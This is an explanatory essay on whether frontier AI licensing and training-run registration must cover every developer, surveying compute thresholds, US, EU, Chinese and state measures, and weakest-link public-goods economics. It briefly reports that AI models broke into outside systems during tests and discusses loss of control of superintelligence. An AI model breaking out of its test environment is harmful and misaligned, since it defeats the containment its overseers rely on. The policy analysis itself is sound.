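# Universal or partial coverage: must frontier AI licensing and training-run registration bind every developer?

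## What licensing and registration are for, and what it means to be outside them

Frontier AI licensing and training-run registration are two proposed government controls on the most capable AI models. Licensing forbids developers from training or releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, unless an authority has given permission. A developer subject to registration must tell an authority about a model or a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but can then go ahead without waiting for an answer.

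Governments use both licensing and registration widely. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it, while a food factory need only register its name, address and types of product. The difference is whether the authority can refuse, and a scheme's name does not reliably show this. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that some schemes called registration work as licensing. For example, US officials weigh a pesticide's costs and benefits before they agree to "register" it.

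Part of the case for both licensing and registration is about competition. A developer that spends months checking a model for dangerous abilities may lose customers to a rival that skips the checks. A rule that binds both keeps either from losing its place in the market by being careful, but the careful developer may be no better off than before if only one is bound. Coverage therefore matters both when companies escape a national law and when countries stay out of an international agreement.

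### The 2023 proposals and the three stages

Licensing became a prominent idea in Washington in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license advanced AI. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley combined licensing and registration in one framework (Stanford HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023).

The modern debate starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a paper written by 24 people from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and that abilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. It proposes a regime with three parts: a process for writing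 safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply.

Anderljung and colleagues considered three ways to enforce the rules, and licensing was more preventive than the other two, voluntary certification and penalties for violations. They thought self-regulation would probably fall short, but they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

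They also asked when a developer should need the licence, and gave reasons to think that requiring it at release, the familiar approach used for drugs, might be too late. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers also test new models on small groups and use them internally well before the public launch, which makes it hard to say when "deployment" starts. And a developer might never release a model, but instead sell the inventions it helps produce.

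Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the law and national security site Lawfare, drew on these concerns to propose licences for data centres, training runs and model releases. In the article's example, Microsoft, which supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT, would need a licence for its high-performance data centres. OpenAI would then apply for one licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved centres and another to offer the finished model to customers.

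Each licence would carry its own conditions. The data centre would have to be physically secure and use secure hardware. During training, the developer would have to control access to the model, guard against insider threats and test the model's abilities regularly. Before release, the developer would have to show that the model behaves safely and fix any problems the tests had found. After release, it would have to monitor for dangerous use. Smith allows for simpler arrangements, such as a single licence at the start with continuing conditions, or a release licence that depends on how the developer trained the model.

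Which developers fall outside a rule depends on the stage it regulates. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the American think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory review of any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. This would cover a foreign company selling there, but not an American company that kept its best model for its own use. A licence for data centres, by contrast, could cover a developer that never sells in the country but rents chips there.

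Registration can apply at the same points as licensing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register a model before deployment, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, its security and the results of any safety tests. For earlier warning, a government could ask for notice of a planned training run or a new computing cluster.

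### Compute thresholds

Any of these rules needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a figure that recurs in laws and proposals, would occupy 4,000 such chips for about three months. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain full speed.

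A threshold for data centres measures speed in operations per second, while a training threshold measures the total number of operations in a run. The campaign group ControlAI proposes both. Developers would need a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A centre running at exactly that speed would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to finish a run at the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover facilities much too slow to train a frontier model in a commercially useful time.

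Regulators count the arithmetic operations used in training, even though the worry is about what a model can do, chiefly because the count is available early. A developer plans its computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler add that more computation generally produces a more capable model, so a developer cannot easily stay below the threshold without ending up with a weaker one. A company that rents out chips can check the total without learning the developer's secrets. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

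Heim and Koessler call training compute an initial filter, which picks out models for closer study but should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. Compute does not measure danger, and changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. *Beyond Training* (2026) also finds thresholds useful as a first screen at the training stage, but no regime it surveys imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a finished model. Whether thresholds still catch the dangerous models is contested.

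### Assurance, equal burden and a ceiling

The coordinating work of these rules has three parts, and they are easy to run together.

The first purpose is assurance, which means letting each developer know what its rivals are doing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, observed that even the companies building these models could only guess what their peers had. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is weeks from a release may cut its own testing short unnecessarily. Between countries, this kind of assurance is called verification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a central means of building confidence that others are keeping an agreement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that it makes coordination possible even between governments that deeply distrust each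 other.

Registration gives developers this assurance only indirectly. Under Hadfield and colleagues' design, developers report the details to the government in confidence. A developer would know that its rivals must report, and because using an unregistered model would be illegal, customers could ask any supplier for proof of registration. Beyond that, the developer would have to trust the authority to monitor its rivals and raise concerns when necessary.

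Equal burden means that rivals bear the same safety costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a free-rider problem in which each AI firm gains when others prevent a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry, but would prefer that the others pay for prevention. The firms could in principle agree to share the cost, but competition law, mutual suspicion and differing views of the risk make agreement difficult. A mandate might therefore raise their profits as well as public safety. Protection is also shared, because one company's strong security helps little if criminals can exploit a competitor's weaker system, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes.

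The third part is a ceiling, a set level that nobody may pass without permission. It is meant for developers who are not deterred by costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* imagines an idealistic founder who does not mind losing money, is sure they have solved the safety problem, and releases a superhuman system over everyone's objections. A refused licence might stop this person even though equal costs would not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes tiered proposals of this sort. Under a 2024 US bill, developers of smaller models would have had to register, and developers of larger ones would have had to obtain a permit before training. Other schemes add a top level that no developer may pass, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety project.

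Registration alone provides only assurance. McKernon and colleagues deliberately limit it to this, saying that a registry should contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards. Under their design, a developer that truthfully reported running no safety tests would have complied fully. Filing burdens everyone equally, but far less than testing or delay would.

Information about rivals can still change what a developer does if it would respond to their caution by being careful too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) models when this is possible. Under its weaker conditions, a race in which everyone accelerates is an equilibrium (no one gains by slowing down alone), but restraint by everyone may be an equilibrium too. In that case, learning that rivals are being careful could be enough to make developers slow down. Under its stronger conditions, the race is the only equilibrium, although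 all would be better off with joint restraint. A developer that learns a rival has paused for testing then has an incentive to overtake it, and only a shared obligation backed by some penalty would restrain either of them.

### Five ways to be outside

An outsider is any developer or country that a regime does not bind, for whatever reason. There are five main ways to become one.

1. A developer can work in another jurisdiction. Some were always there, and others may move. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that customers can use a data centre from a distance, so the centres themselves could relocate to countries with lighter rules. Under an international agreement, a country that has not joined takes all the companies under its laws outside with it.

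2. A developer can stay below the threshold. Most are there simply because they are small, but a developer can also arrange it. *Beyond Training* relays four techniques for getting frontier abilities out of a run that stays under the line: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that already exists, and spending more computation when the model answers.

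3. The law can exempt a category, such as military projects, research or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The category can also be a type of company. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would regulate large developers instead of particular models, which would leave out a small firm with an unusually capable one.

4. A developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme. The freedom to decline may be thinner than it looks. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary" framework for assessing unreleased models, and within weeks, according to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the government had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an American advocacy group, describes the outcome as de facto licensing.

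5. A developer can break the rule in secret. The temptation is plain, since the developer keeps the benefits of a more capable model while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US broadcasting regulator, compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). His agency once closed down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison may flatter the regulator of AI, because a radio station has to broadcast, and inspectors can follow the signal.

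A holdout is an outsider that could join but chooses not to, such as a company that turns down a voluntary scheme or a government that could sign an agreement and does not. A start-up far below the threshold is not a holdout. Secret violators differ from other outsiders because they appear on the list of developers that the regime binds, so every count of coverage includes them and rivals may go on trusting them.

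### One industry, three figures

Coverage is the share of relevant development that a regime binds, and the figure depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical industry, ten developers use 100 units of computing power in total. Three of them use 30 units each and are the only ones able to build models at the leading level of capability. The other seven share the remaining 10 units. A law that binds only the three large developers covers 30% of developers, 90% of computing power, and every developer able to build leading models.

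The regime covers 30% of developers, 90% of the industry's compute and 100% of the developers at the top level of capability. Different events change each figure.

| Situation | By number of developers | By compute | By leading capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law binds the three large developers | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| One of the three moves to a country without the law | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| All three stay, but one small outsider catches up with them | 30% | 90% | 75% |

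In the last row, an official who tracked only the number of developers or their computing power would see no change. An agreement between two governments would bind about 1% of the world's states, but it would cover every model at the leading level if all three large developers worked in those two countries.

So someone who calls a regime "nearly universal" and someone who calls it "full of holes" may both be right. Which of the three figures must be near 100% for assurance, which for an equal burden, and which for a ceiling?

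## Who is covered today, and who is not

No regime in force today covers every developer, all computing power or all leading capability. Judging coverage by capability requires a list of the leading developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. It lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers of frontier models.

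The European Union's rules cover more of these companies than any other jurisdiction's. The United States, where most of them are based, has no federal statute requiring frontier developers to be licensed or registered. It relies on executive measures, which a president can make or cancel alone.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States once had a registration duty. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large training runs to the Commerce Department. The duty applied to current and planned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report how they protected a model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

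The order made no exception for open-weight models, and because it covered planned training runs, officials could have learned of a run before it began. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, leaving no developer covered.

### Executive Order 14409

After that, federal testing depended on agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, announced new agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the White House was considering a broader approach.

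President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies are to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute threshold. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

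A capability test avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but this one has two drawbacks. It tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. Also, a developer cannot score its own model on a classified benchmark, so it has to ask for the result.

All of this is voluntary. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

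### The June interventions

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. Both models became publicly available again on 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had requested the limit. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

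The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though none creates one alone, because officials now set the standard, choose the early users and decide the release date. Some people other than the president's opponents share the complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

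No law forbade OpenAI to launch on 26 June, and it could have refused the request. We can only guess at the consequences of refusing, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) writes that industry executives have said skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards. The order's disclaimer offers little protection, since it limits only what that section of the order authorises and leaves export control laws unchanged.

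So the arrangement worked much like a licence for GPT-5.6. It is harder to call it a licensing regime for the whole industry, because developers cannot look up when they need permission or what they must do to get it. It covers whichever companies officials decide to press, which in June meant two companies.

This approach is a poor way to burden rivals equally because, as the Center for American Progress points out, a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The think tank adds that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, seeking to label the company a supply chain risk. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was legitimate.

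### The unpublished August framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with a group of companies at the White House and decided not to publish it. The public knows about it only through people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar adds that the relevant capabilities are hacking and cybersecurity, and that the framework concerns American companies' models. On that reading, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not.

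This is narrower than the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. It would still cover the three companies at the top of the list, so it could cover much of the leading capability while reaching very few developers. It is not legally binding on anyone, so its legal coverage is zero.

Anderljung and colleagues had worried about the internal use of unreleased models, which Nolan notes earlier governance proposals often overlooked. The review would reportedly restrict such use. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. However, officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the restrictions began.

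Smaller laboratories have complained about the process as well as the content. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room, and Axios found that uninvited companies still did not know what was in the framework. Small and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some open-weight developers do not know whether they could submit a model. Others see an advantage in being left out because they face fewer obstacles as they try to catch up.

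The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the document covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements. In September, the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

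Officials have defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic, told the conservative Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). This distinction matters a great deal for coordination between developers, because a company that wants assurance about its rivals needs to know which of them the government reviews, even if it never sees the test questions. At present, companies can only infer this from news reports.

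### Open-weight models

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to add such models later, Mitchell reported the next day. A week after that, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. No public record shows that it has done so, but the framework is still secret, so the change could have happened unannounced.

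Whether a licensing rule covered a given model would depend largely on the threshold officials chose. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model that it describes as "frontier". In Amazon's own tests on software tasks from its business, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 55.3, while the current closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.8 and 85.3. A rule that compared open models with the best current closed models might leave Ergo out, but one that used the best closed models of the previous generation would include it.

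A mistake in releasing an open-weight model is difficult to correct, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. Only a review before release could stop the model from spreading. Businesses value open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

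The framework would not cover Chinese models even if the White House dropped the exemption for American ones, because it depends on cooperation between the government and developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Washington has other means of reaching those developers, such as chip export rules.

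### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build large models, did not sign.

The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in turn:

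1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent outside auditor makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the people who write them.

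The self-policing accord covers companies whose leaders signed it, and it sets no compute threshold or benchmark. The president called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. Some of them were already doing part of what they promised.

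As written, the accord covers more of AI development than the August framework, since it applies to training and includes Meta and Nvidia, two of the companies the framework may miss. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn only that the company has signed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and might eventually learn more about one another that way. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

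### State laws and bills in Congress

In the United States, only states have passed statutes that specifically bind frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. All of these developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

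Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A small company that trained an enormous model would have only the basic duties.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and its maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million. Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report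 supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California and New York make no exception for open-weight models, so they can reach developers that the federal framework leaves out. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws' definitions do not depend on where a company has its headquarters, but a state could probably do little about a developer in Beijing with no office or sales in that state.

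Congress has several bills before it but has not passed a statute. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan quoted Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, as arguing that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would move authority away from the security officials who now run the reviews.

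The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As a prohibition, it would bind every developer under American law, however small or careful. The number of existing models it covered would depend on how the precursor traits were defined. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that it would cover current models.

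### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed registration duty now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning that it could do damage on a large scale. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is not that dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. The American state laws do not allow either side to challenge the threshold in this way.

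A provider that gives notification must also test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it does not need a licence. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

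The Act applies to companies that place a model on the European market, wherever they are based. It therefore covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as any Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. Open-weight models lose most of their exemptions once they count as having systemic risk.

The main gaps concern models that never reach the market. The Act exempts military and national security uses, along with research and testing before a model goes on sale. The research exemption is already disputed. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, the Commission asked both companies how they contained such experiments, and some lawyers argued that the law did not cover the experiments, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). A company can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did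 in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act, so Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI but must show in some other way that it meets them.

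### China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider cannot launch until the regulator has checked the service, largely for prohibited content, and accepted the filing. The requirement is therefore a licence in effect, like the American pesticide rules. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

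The test does not depend on computing power, so a modest chatbot may need approval while a far more powerful model does not. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing. A service offered only to customers abroad is also not covered.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese rule does not cover these three leading developers. The American framework likewise does not cover Moonshot or Alibaba.

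### The Paris Call and its absentees

International commitments do not fill these gaps. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

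Google and Meta did not join in Paris, but they had accepted voluntary commitments six weeks earlier by signing the White House accord. Microsoft joined in Paris but did not sign the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the agreement places no duty on any developer. Rugaber and colleagues report that President Trump explained his reluctance to go further by saying that the United States was ahead.

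### Coverage compared

| Measure | Who is bound, and by what test | What they must do | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers with training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report plans, security and test results | Smaller runs; since the revocation, everyone |
| US Executive Order 14409 and August 2026 framework | Nobody in law; aimed at closed American models with leading hacking ability | Offer the government up to 30 days' access | Open-weight models, foreign developers, less capable closed models |
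| US export controls, June 2026 (ended 1 July) | Anthropic, by official decision | Withdraw Mythos and Fable | Every other developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories, with no legal force | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Microsoft, Amazon, foreign developers |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | Developers below the compute threshold |
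| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developers of superintelligence or its listed precursors | Stop | Developers beyond American law |
| EU AI Act | Providers on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Military uses, research before sale, models withheld from Europe |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the mainland public that could influence opinion | Pass an assessment and file before launch | Internal use, research, services only for customers abroad |
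| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, with no legal force | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | United States, China, Google, Meta |

None of these measures binds every leading developer at every stage of its work. The EU's and California's laws come closest, but both let the company decide whether to train or release a model. The strongest federal action, the export controls of June 2026, bound one developer for 19 days.

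China's filing rule is the only measure in force in the table that works as a licence, and it applies to launching a public service. No rule in force requires developers to get permission to train a frontier model, although several of the 2023 and 2024 proposals would require a licence at that stage.

The gaps combine when an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The federal framework does not apply to the model's developer, and China's rule does not cover private use abroad. California's law may apply on paper if the training run was large enough. The developer's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether it has offered the model in Europe.

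## The case that coverage must be nearly universal

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the dangers from different developers combine. If each developer adds a small share, a regime that binds most of them removes most of the danger. But if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, the others' care will not prevent it. The case for nearly universal coverage rests on this second possibility. It requires the regime to bind every developer able to cause such a catastrophe, but not a start-up that could not cause one.

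### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

The argument borrows from the economics of public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, in which either the smallest or the largest contribution sets the amount for everyone.

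In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. In the total effort case, the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, and everyone's work adds to that strength. In the weakest link case, safety depends on the wall's height at its lowest point, so whoever built that stretch determines whether the city falls. In the best effort case, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so one good builder is enough. If developer *i* puts effort xᵢ into safety, overall safety is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ for total effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ) for the weakest link and max(x₁, …, xₙ) for best effort.

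A non-participant matters far more in some of these cases than in others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are tiny, but can eradicate polio only if every country takes part.

Hirshleifer predicted that people would underprovide a public good less when the weakest link sets the outcome, even though a single shirker can then ruin everything, and more when the best effort sets it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and confirmed it.

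Suppose, as in Varian's model, that a developer values a safe outcome at v, that each unit of effort costs it c, and that P(x) is the chance of a safe outcome when the least careful developer makes effort x. The developer will match its rivals' effort up to the point where v × P′(x) = c, where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. It won't do more than its rivals, because the extra effort would change nothing, and it won't do less, because it would then be the weak link and suffer from its own shirking. If all the developers are identical, the highest level of effort they can sustain when each acts separately is also the best level for the group.

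Developers may not reach that maximum, because any shared level of care up to it is stable, including none at all. If they expect one another to be careless, they will be careless too. Varian, writing about computer systems, also finds that making people pay for the harm they cause does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A legal standard of due care can, partly because it gives everyone the same level to aim for. Licence conditions could serve the same purpose.

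But AI developers differ, and their differences weaken the case for relying on voluntary care. In the model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of care for everyone. A developer that doubts the danger, or expects large profits from moving quickly, would have a very low ratio. Varian also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of care is very high.

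An outsider saves the expense of precautions, as a country does when it skips a vaccination campaign, but it may also gain an advantage by building the most powerful model. Barrett treats "mutual restraint", meaning agreement on what states ought not to do, separately from weakest-link problems. A ban on training dangerous models seems to be at least as much a case of mutual restraint as a weakest-link problem.

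Even a careful, well-meaning developer could cause the catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. If each of twenty conscientious developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model was safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 88%.

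### Which AI risks have a weakest link

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the three categories to AI. They suggest that a technical breakthrough, such as a way to verify mathematically how a model will behave, is a best-effort good, because everyone could use it once one team found it. Common standards for safety assessment need broad participation. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem because it could endanger everyone wherever it happened, much as a disease can spread from one country to others.

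The risks that experts rate most severe do not all work the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found the highest severity ratings for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, competitive dynamics, and false information.

False information looks most like a total-effort problem, because each careful developer reduces the amount in circulation and one careless developer does not cancel the benefit. Centralization of power depends mainly on the strongest developers, so a regime could exempt many small developers and still address it. Cyberattacks are a mixture. Criminals can choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards, but the damage also grows with the number of attacks, and a good defensive tool from one developer can protect many victims.

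Biological weapons come closer to a weakest-link problem. A group that wants help with a pathogen needs only one sufficiently capable model, so the public is no safer if nineteen models refuse and a twentieth helps. The group would still need materials and laboratory skill, and health services could limit the harm. Losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, fits the weakest-link pattern most closely, because people might not be able to recover from the first occurrence.

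### Superintelligence built anywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in a Lawfare review). They believe nobody knows how to make such a system do what its builders intend, so the builders' nationality and motives would make no difference.

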